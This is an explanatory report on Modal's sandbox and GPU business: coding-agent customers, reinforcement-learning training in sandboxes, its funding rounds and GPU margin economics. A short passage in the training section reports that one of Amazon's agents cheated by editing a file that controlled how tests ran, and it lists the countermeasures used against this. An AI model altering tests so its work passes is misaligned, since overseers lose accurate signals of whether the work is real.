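Lovable planned a promotional weekend for June 2025 and doubted that its supplier could handle the traffic. It tried building its own system on Kubernetes, then moved to Modal. Modal (2025) reported that users made about 250,000 apps in 48 hours, using more than a million sandboxes. Up to 20,000 sandboxes ran at once, although Modal's *Code Sandbox for AI* gives the peak as 25,000. Lovable also cut its code for managing sandboxes from 15,000 lines to 700.

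Ramp, a financial technology company, uses sandboxes to run Inspect, a coding agent for its own staff. An employee describes a change in a Slack message, and the agent works on it in the background, in the cloud. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026) explains how Ramp made the agent start quickly. Every 30 minutes, a scheduled job copies Ramp's code into a sandbox, installs everything it needs and takes a file system snapshot. A new session starts from the latest snapshot and fetches only the changes from the past half hour, so the agent can begin within seconds.

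The sandbox also contains the databases and other services that Ramp's software depends on, plus a web browser. After changing a page, the agent can open it, take a screenshot and check the result. Hundreds of these sessions can run at once.

Inspect's share of Ramp's merged pull requests, the proposed code changes that the company has approved and added to its codebase, grew quickly. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) put the share at 30% in January, Workman put it at about half in February, and Modal put it at 70% in May. Linear's undated customer story, *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp's merged PRs*, gives the highest figure.

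These percentages count pull requests, so a corrected typo counts the same as a new payment system. They don't show how much of Ramp's code Inspect wrote, or how much of that code Ramp's engineers had to fix. Modal and Linear both sell to Ramp and use it in their marketing. Still, the trend is clear, and Linear reported that Ramp's bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

### One training run

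AI labs use sandboxes on a larger scale, to train the models behind such agents. Yan and colleagues explain how a reinforcement learning run on programming tasks works, using Amazon's system as an example.

Each task consists of a software project with a known bug, a description of the bug and a set of tests. The training software starts a sandbox with a copy of the project. The model issues a command, the sandbox runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next one. When the model ends its attempt, the training software extracts its changes and applies them to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox. It runs the tests there and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails.

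The trainer compares the model's attempts at each task with one another. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, give the usual formula for this, which without a small correction term is:

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)
```

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly the trainer pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about 1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, though the sandboxes cost just as much.

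A run with 1,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 30 commands per attempt needs 64,000 sandboxes and executes 1.92 million commands. Testing every attempt in a second sandbox brings the total to 128,000 sandboxes. If an attempt takes ten minutes, 1,000 sandboxes running in parallel take almost 11 hours to complete all the attempts, while 64,000 take ten minutes.

Published runs vary widely in size. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) made 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, using 128 sandboxes, for each update of the model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) allowed up to 200 steps per attempt and drew on more than 20,000 images with software projects already installed. Amazon's runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each.

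Demand also comes in bursts. In one group of Amazon's runs, the training software requested an average of 1.8 new sandboxes a second, but 132 in one second when two runs started together. As with GPUs, a lab that owned enough machines for such peaks would leave most of them idle the rest of the time.

### What slow sandboxes cost

Many labs keep updating the model while some attempts are still running. If the trainer updates the model every five minutes and an attempt takes 20, the model has changed four times by the time the result arrives. If a slow sandbox adds ten minutes, it has changed six times. The trainer is then updating the model based on an older version's mistakes, which the current version may no longer make.

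Du and colleagues limit how old an attempt may be, and they correct for the remaining difference with a ratio:

```
σ = (probability under the current model / probability under the old model)^(1/n)
```

The two probabilities are each model's chance of writing exactly what the old model wrote in that attempt, and n is the number of tokens in the attempt. A ratio near 1 means the two models still behave alike. When the ratio moves too far from 1, the trainer limits the attempt's influence, so part of the work in the sandbox is wasted.

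Amplify Partners argues from this that faster sandboxes directly improve learning. Amazon's measurements support a weaker claim. Its trainer spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for new attempts, but mostly for reasons other than a shortage of sandboxes. Getting the sandbox for an attempt took at most 0.9% of the trainer's time, and getting a fresh one for the tests usually took another 4.5% to 6.8%. The sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action.

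Amazon also tried keeping test sandboxes ready in advance. The typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the system reserved almost two and a half times as much processor time, and three pairs of runs showed no clear gain in training speed. But when Amazon limited the supply to 32 ready sandboxes and replaced them slowly, half of the tests had to wait for a new one, typically for 39 seconds, and the share of the trainer's time lost to these waits rose to 13%.

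Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on speed. They work for Daytona, which competes with Modal in selling sandboxes. They compared plain containers, a hosted sandbox service, Kubernetes and virtual machines from a cloud provider. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but on realistic tasks the gap between the hosted service and the virtual machines shrank to a factor of 1.9. An attempt with 150 steps took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest. Over a million attempts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. The comparison leaves out the model's thinking time, which at Amazon took up most of each attempt.

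Sandbox errors can be worse than delays. *INTELLECT-3*'s developers discarded any attempt whose sandbox failed, so that the model wouldn't learn from a false result. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fault that was harder to notice. It left the model with empty output for about 40 steps in a row and made the reward meaningless. Amazon checked 500 solutions that should all have been correct and found that the verdict on 15 depended on the sandbox's settings. Blocking internet access was enough to change the verdict on 11 of those.

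Models also learn to cheat on tests. One of Amazon's agents bypassed them by editing a file that controlled how they ran, so Amazon now removes such files from the agent's changes. Du and colleagues hide the project's history and restrict internet access to keep agents from finding information about the tests.

### Why idle sandboxes can be cheap

Amazon estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs. If a lab's sandboxes cost 3% as much as its GPUs, paying twice as much for them adds about 3% to the total bill, which is worthwhile if the better sandboxes shorten the run by more than 3%.

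Sandboxes also use much less processor time and memory than customers request. In a sample of 198 sandboxes at Amazon, they used 10.5% of the requested processor time and 1.9% of the requested memory. Amazon still reserves the full amount, so one type of machine with 96 virtual processors has room for only 21 of Amazon's standard sandboxes.

Modal advises customers to reserve almost no processor capacity or memory and lets a sandbox use more as needed. Amazon's standard sandbox has one physical core and 8 GiB of memory, which would cost about 33 cents an hour at Modal's prices if the customer paid for all of it. At the average usage in Amazon's sample, Modal would charge 2 to 4 cents an hour, depending on how unevenly the sandbox used its core.

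Modal can charge so little because a single machine holds hundreds of sandboxes, according to Amplify Partners. If they all got busy at once, Modal would have to slow some of them down or keep more capacity in reserve.

### How many ran at once

Between 2023 and May 2026, customers launched more than a billion sandboxes on Modal. For comparison, Amazon's 122 training runs created 3.1 million in two weeks. Modal's total doesn't show how many sandboxes it can run at once, and the published figures for that conflict.

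| Sandboxes at once | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or 25,000 | Lovable's peak in June 2025 | Modal |
| Tens of thousands | What Modal regularly runs for customers | Modal |
| Hundreds of thousands | What Modal handles for its customers | Amplify Partners |
| About 100,000 | Training at one unnamed AI lab | Amplify Partners |

Amplify's figures are higher than Modal's description of its regular traffic. Amplify may have counted peaks, or the two may have written at different times. Amplify's figures are the weaker evidence because it owns shares in Modal and didn't name the lab. They could still be right, since Amazon ran 11,858 sandboxes at once on a single cluster, though those sandboxes were very small.

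Scott Wu, chief executive of the coding company Cognition, said in Modal's May announcement that Modal ran Cognition's live inference and its reinforcement learning, which used "millions of sandboxes." Amplify reported that Meta had used Modal for the reinforcement learning behind an open model that writes code.

Large companies can also build such a system themselves. Amazon's researchers first used a sandbox service from Amazon's cloud division, but it offered only one sandbox size, didn't support custom images, and limited how fast they could stop sandboxes. They then wrote their own system and plan to release its main parts for free.

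The unnamed lab told Modal that it wanted to run a million sandboxes at once. When Amplify wrote, Modal could start hundreds per second for a single customer. If each sandbox lasts ten minutes, keeping 100,000 running takes about 170 new ones every second, which Modal could manage. A million would take about 1,700 per second, and Modal's scheduler, which tracked every machine and sandbox in one place, was becoming the bottleneck.

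## September 2025 to May 2026: fivefold revenue growth and two funding rounds

In March 2025, three months before Lovable's promotional weekend, Modal's revenue was $3.3 million a month, or nearly $40 million annualized. The Information, a technology news site, got the figure from someone with direct knowledge of a funding deal Modal was negotiating. Baseten, a rival that runs AI models for other companies, had annualized revenue of $30 million that month.

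Modal then grew by about 7% a month until September 2025, when annualized revenue was $60 million. Over the next eight months it grew by about 22% a month, reaching about $300 million. *Exclusive-Modal Labs valued at $4.65 billion as AI coding takes off*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman based on an interview with Bernhardsson, gives both revenue figures. Bernhardsson wrote in October 2026 that the run rate had just passed $1 billion after growing more than 15-fold in a year. That implies a run rate of at most about $67 million a year earlier, which is consistent with the September figure.

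| Date | Event | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | | nearly $40 million | | The Information |
| 29 September 2025 | Series B | $60 million | $1.1 billion | Bubna, Seetharaman |
| Early 2026 | First part of the Series C | | $2.5 billion | Seetharaman |
| 13 May 2026 | Report of new talks | | about $4.5 billion | The Information |
| 21 May 2026 | Modal announces the Series C | over $300 million | $4.65 billion | Modal |

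### $80 million or $87 million

Press reports differ on the size of the Series B. SiliconANGLE's *Modal Labs raises $80M to simplify cloud AI infrastructure* (2025) gives $80 million, while Axios (2025) gives $87 million, the figure Bernhardsson told its reporter on the day of the announcement. The discrepancy probably started with Modal's announcement, in which Bubna put $87 million in the title and "more than $80M" in the first sentence.

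The same announcement gives Modal's total funding as $111 million, which confirms that the round was $87 million, not $80 million. Modal had previously raised $23 million, so the total implies a round of about $88 million, and the $1 million difference is due to rounding.

Lux Capital, already a shareholder, led the round, and the round's investors got about 8% of the company. The Information reported in mid-2025 that Modal was discussing raising roughly $75 million at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion. The final pre-money valuation was $1.01 billion, so Modal sold slightly more stock than it had discussed, at almost the same price.

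### One Series C, two prices

On 13 May 2026 The Information reported that Modal was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. That was 80% higher than its valuation a few months earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about $2.5 billion. Eight days later Modal announced a $355 million Series C at a $4.65 billion valuation. General Catalyst and Redpoint led the round, and the new investors included Menlo Ventures, Bain Capital Ventures and Accel.

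Modal left the $2.5 billion valuation out of its announcement but confirmed it to Reuters. According to Seetharaman, the first group of investors bought at that valuation. More investors then approached Bernhardsson, and Modal sold them a second tranche at a $4.65 billion valuation. Accel and Menlo were in the second group. General Catalyst was probably in the first, because *Modal in talks to raise at $4.5B valuation* (Drecksler, 2026) already listed it as a shareholder during the May talks.

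Neither Modal's announcement nor the Reuters report gives the size of each tranche. Drecksler, who writes a newsletter for online retailers, put the amount under discussion in May at $150 million to $250 million, without naming a source. If the second tranche was $200 million, the middle of that range, the first was $155 million. The table below shows what each group would have received with tranches of those sizes, assuming each valuation includes the money from its own tranche and Modal issued no other shares.

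| | First tranche | Second tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $155 million | $200 million |
| Valuation | $2.5 billion | $4.65 billion |
| Share of the company after the round | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Price of each 1% | $26 million | $46.5 million |

The two groups together own 10.2%. If everyone had paid the higher price, $355 million would have bought only 7.6%. The average price corresponds to a valuation of about $3.5 billion, or between $3.2 billion and $3.8 billion across Drecksler's range.

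On these numbers, the first group's shares gained 78% in a few months. The valuation rose more, by 86%, because the new valuation includes the $200 million in cash that the second group invested.

### Why sell at two prices

Rounds like this became common in 2025 and 2026, especially among AI companies. Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a lawyer who works on such deals, describes the usual version. A lead investor commits at a valuation of, say, $200 million, and three to eight weeks later other investors buy at a valuation of $500 million.

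The company may accept a low first price to get a particular investor. A well-known venture firm helps attract other investors, and some firms use their reputation to demand a discount. Starcloud, which plans data centers in space, announced a $170 million raise at a $1.1 billion valuation in March 2026. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, Benchmark alone led the first tranche at a $250 million valuation, and the second closed days later at more than four times the price.

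Little can change at a company in a few days, so Starcloud's second price mostly reflects the value of Benchmark's name. Modal's two tranches, however, seem to have been months apart. Foley considers a higher second price justified when something important has happened between tranches, such as large new orders. At Modal's average growth rate over the period, revenue would rise 78% in just under three months, so the price could have risen by the same percentage without investors valuing the company at a higher multiple of revenue.

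The Series C was closer to two rounds under one name, and they came quickly even for a popular start-up. In a May 2026 column for The Information, Katie Roof wrote that such companies used to raise money every 12 to 18 months, but that some now waited only two months or even two weeks.

Investors in the first round took more risk because they bought before several months of fast growth had appeared in Modal's accounts. Investors in the second round had seen that growth but paid a much higher price. If the next round had valued Modal at $3.5 billion, the first group would still have had a gain and the second a loss. The October valuation gave both groups large paper gains.

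Some of the $355M came in at a lower price, although the headline "$355M at a $4.65B valuation" suggests otherwise. The headline gives only the higher price because a post-money valuation applies the latest price to every share.

The larger number helps companies impress customers and recruit staff, whom start-ups pay partly in shares. Critics worry about employees for the same reason. An engineer offered 0.01% of Modal in May would have valued the offer at $465,000 based on the headline valuation, but at about $350,000 based on the average price investors paid. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, called it "deceptive" for companies to mention only the higher valuation.

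Estimates of how often this happens vary a lot. Carta, which keeps shareholder records for start-ups, counted 20 such deals in six to twelve months, according to Foley. One venture investor told Newcomer that these deals made up about a quarter of those he had seen recently, and six others gave similar estimates. These investors specialize in young companies, where the practice may be more common.

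### How much of the growth came from coding

In May 2026, Bernhardsson told Seetharaman, "Coding for the last six months has been driving everything." Modal's own figures don't support that claim, at least if "coding" means sandboxes for coding agents.

Modal wrote that sandboxes brought in "more than a third" of its revenue at the time, which would be a little over $100 million of the $300 million. Even if sandboxes had earned nothing in September, they would explain only about half of the increase since then. Revenue from the rest of Modal's business must have roughly tripled, from at most $60 million in September to nearly $200 million in May. In *Why AI Infrastructure must evolve for Agent Experience*, a Latent Space interview soon after the Series C, Bubna called inference that scales up and down quickly Modal's "biggest use case".

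But coding companies also buy inference. Cognition runs both its sandboxes and its live models on Modal, and labs that train coding models there need GPUs. So some of the $200 million comes from coding, but Modal hasn't said how much.

The customers that Modal and Reuters named in 2025 and 2026 do many different things:

| Customer | What it uses Modal for | Mainly coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition, Lovable | Coding agents and app building | Yes |
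| Meta | Training a model that writes code | Yes |
| Ramp | Its internal coding agent, and an accounting agent for customers | Mostly |
| DoorDash | Agents for merchants, and taking AI projects from experiment to production | No |
| Suno | Generating songs | No |
| Physical Intelligence | Controlling robots | No |
| Chai Discovery | Designing antibodies and other drug research | No |
| Hedge funds and two weather forecasters | Not specified | Probably not |

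Suno generates millions of songs a day, and its GPU use goes from almost none to thousands and back. Physical Intelligence needs fast responses for its robots, and its co-founder said Modal adds less than 10 milliseconds to each request.

Drug researchers and weather forecasters often run large batches of calculations. Bubna told Latent Space that companies in computational biology don't much care when their results arrive, and that Modal was building a cheaper service that would return results within about a day. These jobs can run on GPUs that live services aren't using, which raises Modal's utilization.

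Modal's customer list shows that it was not only a coding business by May. But the list doesn't show who pays the most, and Modal picks the names it publishes. Cognition alone might spend more than all the biotech companies together.

Bernhardsson may also have meant something broader, since Seetharaman paraphrased him as saying that revenue rose because more companies were building products with AI-written code. That explanation would cover a biotech company if a coding agent wrote the program that runs its calculations on Modal.

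Such an effect is plausible because a coding agent can request a GPU on Modal by adding one line to a program, without managing Kubernetes files. Bubna said that models before Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, weren't good at writing programs for Modal and that newer ones often succeed at the first attempt. Easier programming would bring Modal more customers of every kind, which could explain why its other products tripled. But neither founder gave figures for this, and the same growth could have come from existing customers whose own products became popular.

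AI coding was probably the largest new source of revenue in those months. Modal had offered sandboxes since 2023, but the rapid growth came only once models could work through long programming tasks. Much of the remaining growth came from companies that run their own models.

### Companies that run their own models

A company that wants to use AI can pay for access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which run the models and keep the weights secret. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on any suitable GPU. Modal argued in May that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, both from China, had become good enough for commercial products, and that free software for running them had matured. It named DoorDash and Reducto among the companies taking ownership of their models.

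If a company answers customer-service questions with a model from OpenAI, OpenAI provides the GPUs and Modal earns nothing. If the company then decides to adapt an open-weight model to its own conversations, it first has to clean up its old transcripts, perhaps on hundreds of processors for an hour. It fine-tunes several versions of the model on a few GPUs each and tests them on thousands of past questions. The best version then answers customers day and night, using many more GPUs at noon than at 3 a.m. When a better open-weight model comes out, the company repeats the process.

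These steps need different amounts of computing power for different lengths of time, which suits billing by the second. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Modal* (2026) adds that demand for this work is growing faster than the supply of engineers who can program GPUs. Many companies would have to hire such engineers to do this work themselves.

Speed is one reason to hire them or to pay Modal. A language model normally generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculation itself. Speculative decoding reduces the number of reads without changing the quality of the answers. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model needs a third as many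 passes.

Bubna told Latent Space that rewriting the GPU code usually increases speed by a few percent, while better guesses can multiply it. The small model guesses best when its training data resembles the customer's real traffic. Modal planned to keep retraining it automatically as that traffic changed. Until then, Modal had mostly left the inner workings of models to its customers, and Bubna acknowledged that this had been a gap.

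Suno and Physical Intelligence developed their own models, so they aren't evidence of a move to open-weight models. Suno's models have a completely custom design that no standard service would run. Suno trains them elsewhere and uses Modal for all its inference. Companies like these two were Modal's first successful market, well before DeepSeek became popular.

The evidence for the newer shift is thinner. It comes from Modal, which sells the service, and General Catalyst, a Modal shareholder, and neither published figures. A company that switches to an open-weight model can also buy tokens from a provider such as Fireworks instead of running the model itself.

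Bubna expected thousands more companies to adapt and deploy open models. He said Modal had avoided selling ready-made models through an API because some of that business came from hobbyists who were quick to leave. That same summer, Modal began selling Kimi K3 by the token.

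## 2026: reselling scarce GPUs and what is left as profit

Modal's revenue grew fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, but much of that money goes to the companies that own the machines. Modal pays for every hour it holds a GPU, while customers pay only for the seconds they use. The gross margin on a GPU is therefore

```
gross margin = 1 − c / (p × u)
```

Here c is what Modal pays for the GPU per hour, p is what it charges per hour, and u is the utilization. The numbers in this table are invented:

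| Cost c | Price p | Utilization u | Revenue per rented hour | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $4 | 80% | $3.20 | 22% |
| $2.50 | $4 | 90% | $3.60 | 31% |
| $3.00 | $4 | 80% | $3.20 | 6% |
| $3.00 | $4 | 70% | $2.80 | −7% |

If a GPU costs Modal 50 cents more per hour, Modal's profit on each hour it rents falls from 70 cents to 20 cents. Modal breaks even when utilization equals the GPU's hourly cost divided by the hourly price it charges customers, which is 62.5% at a cost of $2.50 and 75% at $3.

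The formula leaves out smaller direct costs, such as storage and networking. It also uses the list price for every customer, but large customers get volume discounts, which lower p.

### How pooling raises utilization

A company that runs its own GPUs needs enough for its busiest hours. Suppose it uses 10 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 5. If it keeps two standard deviations more than the average, it has 20 GPUs and uses half of them on average.

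Now suppose Modal serves n companies like this one, and their demand varies independently. Average demand is 10n, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, because one company's rush often coincides with another's quiet hour. Under the same rule for spare capacity, utilization is

```
u = 10n / (10n + 2 × 5 × √n) = 1 / (1 + 1/√n)
```

This gives 50% for one customer, 67% for four, 83% for 25 and 91% for a hundred.

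Real customers' demand isn't independent, because those in the same time zone tend to be busy at the same hours. If the correlation between any two customers' demand is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together, a hundred customers need about 1,456 GPUs, up from 1,100. Utilization drops from 91% to 69%. At a cost of $2.50 and a price of $4, the gross margin drops from 31% to 9%.

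Modal therefore benefits from having many customers of different kinds, including some, like the drug researchers, whose work can wait until demand is low.

### When a customer should reserve its own GPUs

A customer that reserves a GPU for r dollars an hour pays for every hour, whether or not it uses the GPU. On Modal it pays an average of p × u an hour, where u is now the customer's own utilization. Modal is cheaper when u is below r/p.

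Modal charges $4.29 an hour for an H100. For comparison, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two market prices from mid-October. An index of actual transactions at neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in GPUs, was $2.74. The median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Neither is strictly a reservation price, but they give a reasonable range for one.

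Compared with renting a GPU continuously at $2.74 an hour, Modal is cheaper for customers who use the GPU less than 64% of the time. If continuous rental is $3.53 an hour, the threshold is 82%. Customers who require a particular region may pay Modal up to 1.75 times as much, or $7.51 an hour. At that price, the thresholds fall to 36% and 47%.

If Modal and its customer can rent GPUs at the same price, they have the same break-even utilization. The customer saves money by using Modal when its own utilization is below that level, and Modal makes a profit when the utilization of its whole pool is above it. For example, at a rent of $3 an hour, a customer with 50% utilization pays $6 for each hour of useful work on GPUs it rents itself. Modal, with 85% utilization, pays $3.53, so both are better off at any price between those two.

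This also means Modal can lose its best customers as they grow. A start-up whose product succeeds and keeps thousands of GPUs running day and night can rent them directly for less.

### What a GPU cost in 2026

The spot price of Nvidia's B200 GPU, the price for immediate use without a long contract, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, according to *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026). The increase came around the time that AI labs released new models.

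Modal's list price for a B200 was $6.25 an hour in June. At 85% utilization, a company charging that price would have had a gross margin of 57% on GPUs rented at $2.31 an hour and 7% on GPUs rented at $4.95. Drecksler warned in May that increases in GPU rental prices could reduce Modal's margins.

Modal then raised most of its GPU prices. The table compares its June price list with the one from early December, converted to hourly rates.

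| GPU | June | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $6.25 | $7.49 | +20% |
| H200 | $4.54 | $4.99 | +10% |
| H100 | $3.95 | $4.29 | +9% |
| A100, 80 GB | $2.50 | $2.69 | +8% |
| L4 | $0.80 | $0.74 | −7% |
| A10 | $1.10 | $0.99 | −10% |

CostBench's *All Modal Plans & Pricing* already listed the higher H100 price on 29 July. Modal left its CPU and memory prices unchanged and cut prices for some of its weakest GPUs. It probably raised its other GPU prices because its own costs had gone up, but the price lists don't show whether the increases covered those costs.

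By November some market prices were higher than Modal's. SpaceX, which also rents out computing power, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. It also offered H200s for delivery in early 2027 at about $5, roughly 23% below the going rate. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, cites the chip research firm SemiAnalysis for these figures. That discount implies a going rate of about $6.50 for an H200, compared with Modal's list price of $4.99.

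If Modal paid $6.50, it would lose money on every H200 it rented out at list price, even with no idle time. It must be getting many of its GPUs for much less, for example under older contracts, or accepting losses on some of them.

The H200 figure is also hard to reconcile with the $2.74 that EconoTimes gives for an H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and Modal charges only 16% more for it. The two figures probably cover different kinds of deals. SemiAnalysis's H100 index, for instance, combines list prices from large clouds, small clouds and marketplaces with contract prices from surveys, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

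Any estimate of Modal's profit depends heavily on the assumed cost of its GPUs. At 85% utilization, its gross margin on an H100 would be 25% if the GPU costs $2.74 and 3% if it costs $3.53.

### Longer contracts and more suppliers

Modal's customers can leave at any second, but its suppliers increasingly want multi-year commitments. Tuhin Srivastava, who runs Modal's rival Baseten, said that a good cloud would rent out B200s only on three- to five-year contracts and wanted 20% to 30% of the total upfront, according to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*. At an assumed $4 an hour each, a thousand GPUs cost $105 million over three years. The renter would owe $21 million to $32 million of that before earning anything from the GPUs, so resellers need a lot of cheap capital.

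Companies that avoid long commitments pay much more for computing capacity. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses company disclosures to compare contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of computing capacity. The right-hand columns below convert those figures to hourly prices per GPU, assuming that each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. They also show the gross margin at 85% utilization on a GPU that rents for $8.99 an hour, Modal's price for a B300.

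| Length of contract | Price per megawatt per year | Price per GPU-hour | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | about $9.10 | −19% |
| 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.60 | up to 40% |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.20 to $4.30 | 44% to 71% |

These margins are rough because the contracts cover different chips and some companies count megawatts differently. The cheapest contract is Microsoft's, and Modal can't expect the same terms. Still, the gap is large enough that a reseller could hardly make money on new chips with short contracts alone.

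Modal could hardly get GPUs for most of 2026. Large AI labs and cloud companies, which could borrow more easily than smaller firms, tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years. The market for contracts shorter than three years almost stopped, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Modal's method of choosing the cheapest machines across clouds is less useful when few are available.

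Modal responded by finding more sellers. Seetharaman reported that it worked with five cloud companies in 2025 and 13 by May 2026, including some that Bernhardsson had never heard of before. By October it had more than 20. Bernhardsson still described GPUs as scarce in that month's funding announcement.

Using more suppliers makes Modal less dependent on any one of them but adds work and risk. Srivastava thought only about 12 GPU clouds were good and called many of the new ones "grifty" because they had never run a data center. His company, Baseten, used 18 clouds and met every day at 4 p.m. to divide up its capacity. Fireworks draws on more than 20 suppliers (Quartz, 2026), so Modal's long list is no longer unusual.

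Some resellers have begun to buy chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. A company that owns its chips no longer pays a cloud provider's profit margin, but it has to fund the purchase and may be left with chips that nobody wants. Modal hasn't published how much of its capacity is on long contracts.

### When prices fall

Contract prices for the B300 and for the GB300, which combines the same GPUs with Nvidia's own CPU, fell 10% in November 2026. Citing SemiAnalysis data, 华尔街见闻 reported that this was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

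SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply, not weaker demand. Nvidia and several partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to the market, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts and planned to rent some of it out short-term. New US export rules had also forced about 300 megawatts away from foreign customers. Buyers could now book up to 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

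Demand may also have weakened a little. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between the GPUs, and that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower networks were getting cheaper. Musk sells computing power and has an interest in high prices, although SpaceX was also looking for GB300s to rent. If he is right, the fall in prices helps Modal, because most of its customers' programs run on one GPU or a few.

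But lower prices help only with GPUs that Modal hasn't rented yet. Suppose a reseller commits to paying $3 an hour per GPU for three years. The market price then drops to $2, and a new competitor rents at that price and charges customers $3.20. If the older company matches the competitor's price and both sell 85% of the hours they rent, each takes in an average of $2.72 for every hour it pays for. The older company loses 28 cents an hour, and the new one keeps 72 cents.

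Dina (2026), writing about another GPU company in *Runpod hits $1bn valuation on $100M raise*, noted that scarce chips raise a reseller's costs while plentiful chips weaken its pricing power. A reseller does best when it has bought capacity cheaply before a shortage. That can happen through luck as well as skill, and the advantage lasts only until the contracts run out.

### What rivals earn

Investors have questioned the margins of "cloud GPU resellers" since at least 2025, when The Information reported their doubts in an article about Modal. Neither Modal nor Baseten has made its gross margin public. In its profile of Fireworks AI, Sacra estimates the company's gross margin at about 50%, and Fireworks has told investors that it is aiming for 60%. For Together AI, another company that runs open models, Sacra's *Together AI pressures Baseten Model APIs* gives about 45%. Subscription software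 companies typically have gross margins above 70%.

These estimates suggest that reselling GPUs can be a decent business, but they are a poor guide to Modal because Fireworks, and to a lesser extent Together, sells tokens. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and produces $5 worth of tokens in that time, a margin of 40%. If engineers make the model 20% faster, the GPU produces $6 worth and the margin rises to 50%. A customer that pays Modal by the second keeps the savings from a faster model, so Modal gains only if the customer then does more work or is less likely to leave.

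To earn a 50% margin on H100s at its list price and 85% utilization, Modal would have to pay $1.82 an hour to rent them. That is a third below the lower of the two October prices. The margins of Fireworks and Together are more relevant to the models that Modal started selling by the token in 2026.

Baseten charges more than Modal for GPU time. In May 2026 its list price for an H100 was $6.50 an hour, and the GPU cloud CoreWeave charged $6.16, according to Compare GPU Clouds' *GPU Cloud Comparison 2026* (2026). If Baseten and Modal both rented H100s at $3.53 an hour, Baseten would break even at 54% utilization and Modal at 82%. Srivastava put Baseten's utilization in the mid-90% range. Some of Baseten's customers pay to reserve GPUs, so that figure may include reserved GPUs that are idle.

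Modal's low price may reflect cheaper GPUs, higher utilization or a thinner margin. Modal may also be choosing to grow first and raise prices later. The list prices are consistent with all of these explanations.

### Competition from the large clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply GPUs to companies like Modal and also compete with them. According to Sacra, Amazon's SageMaker can now shut down all of a customer's GPUs when there are no requests, so the customer stops paying, and Google and Microsoft have similar products. Sacra's *Hyperscaler Bundles Undercut Modal* argues that a large cloud can offer cheap GPU time as a small part of a contract that also covers storage, databases and security, while Modal has to win the same customer with its product alone.

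A large cloud also has lower costs because it owns the machines. Suppose a GPU costs Amazon $2 an hour, while Modal pays $3 an hour to rent one. If both charge $3.50 an hour and customers use the GPUs 80% of the time, each company takes in an average of $2.80 an hour per GPU. Amazon makes 80 cents an hour and Modal loses 20 cents.

During a shortage, however, Amazon has little reason to do this. It could rent the same GPU to Modal or anyone else for $3 an hour with no idle time, which is more than the $2.80 it would get from selling it by the second. If GPUs become plentiful and some would otherwise sit idle, any price above the cost of electricity is better than nothing. The large clouds are therefore more dangerous to Modal in a glut than they were for most of 2026.

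Companies often commit to spending a certain amount with Amazon or Google, and Modal benefits because enterprise customers can use that money to pay for it through the clouds' online marketplaces. Modal can then run the work on whichever provider's GPUs are cheapest. Sacra's *Modal's hybrid procurement and margin advantage* describes this as a way to protect Modal's margin. But the clouds run those marketplaces, and Modal doesn't control their terms.

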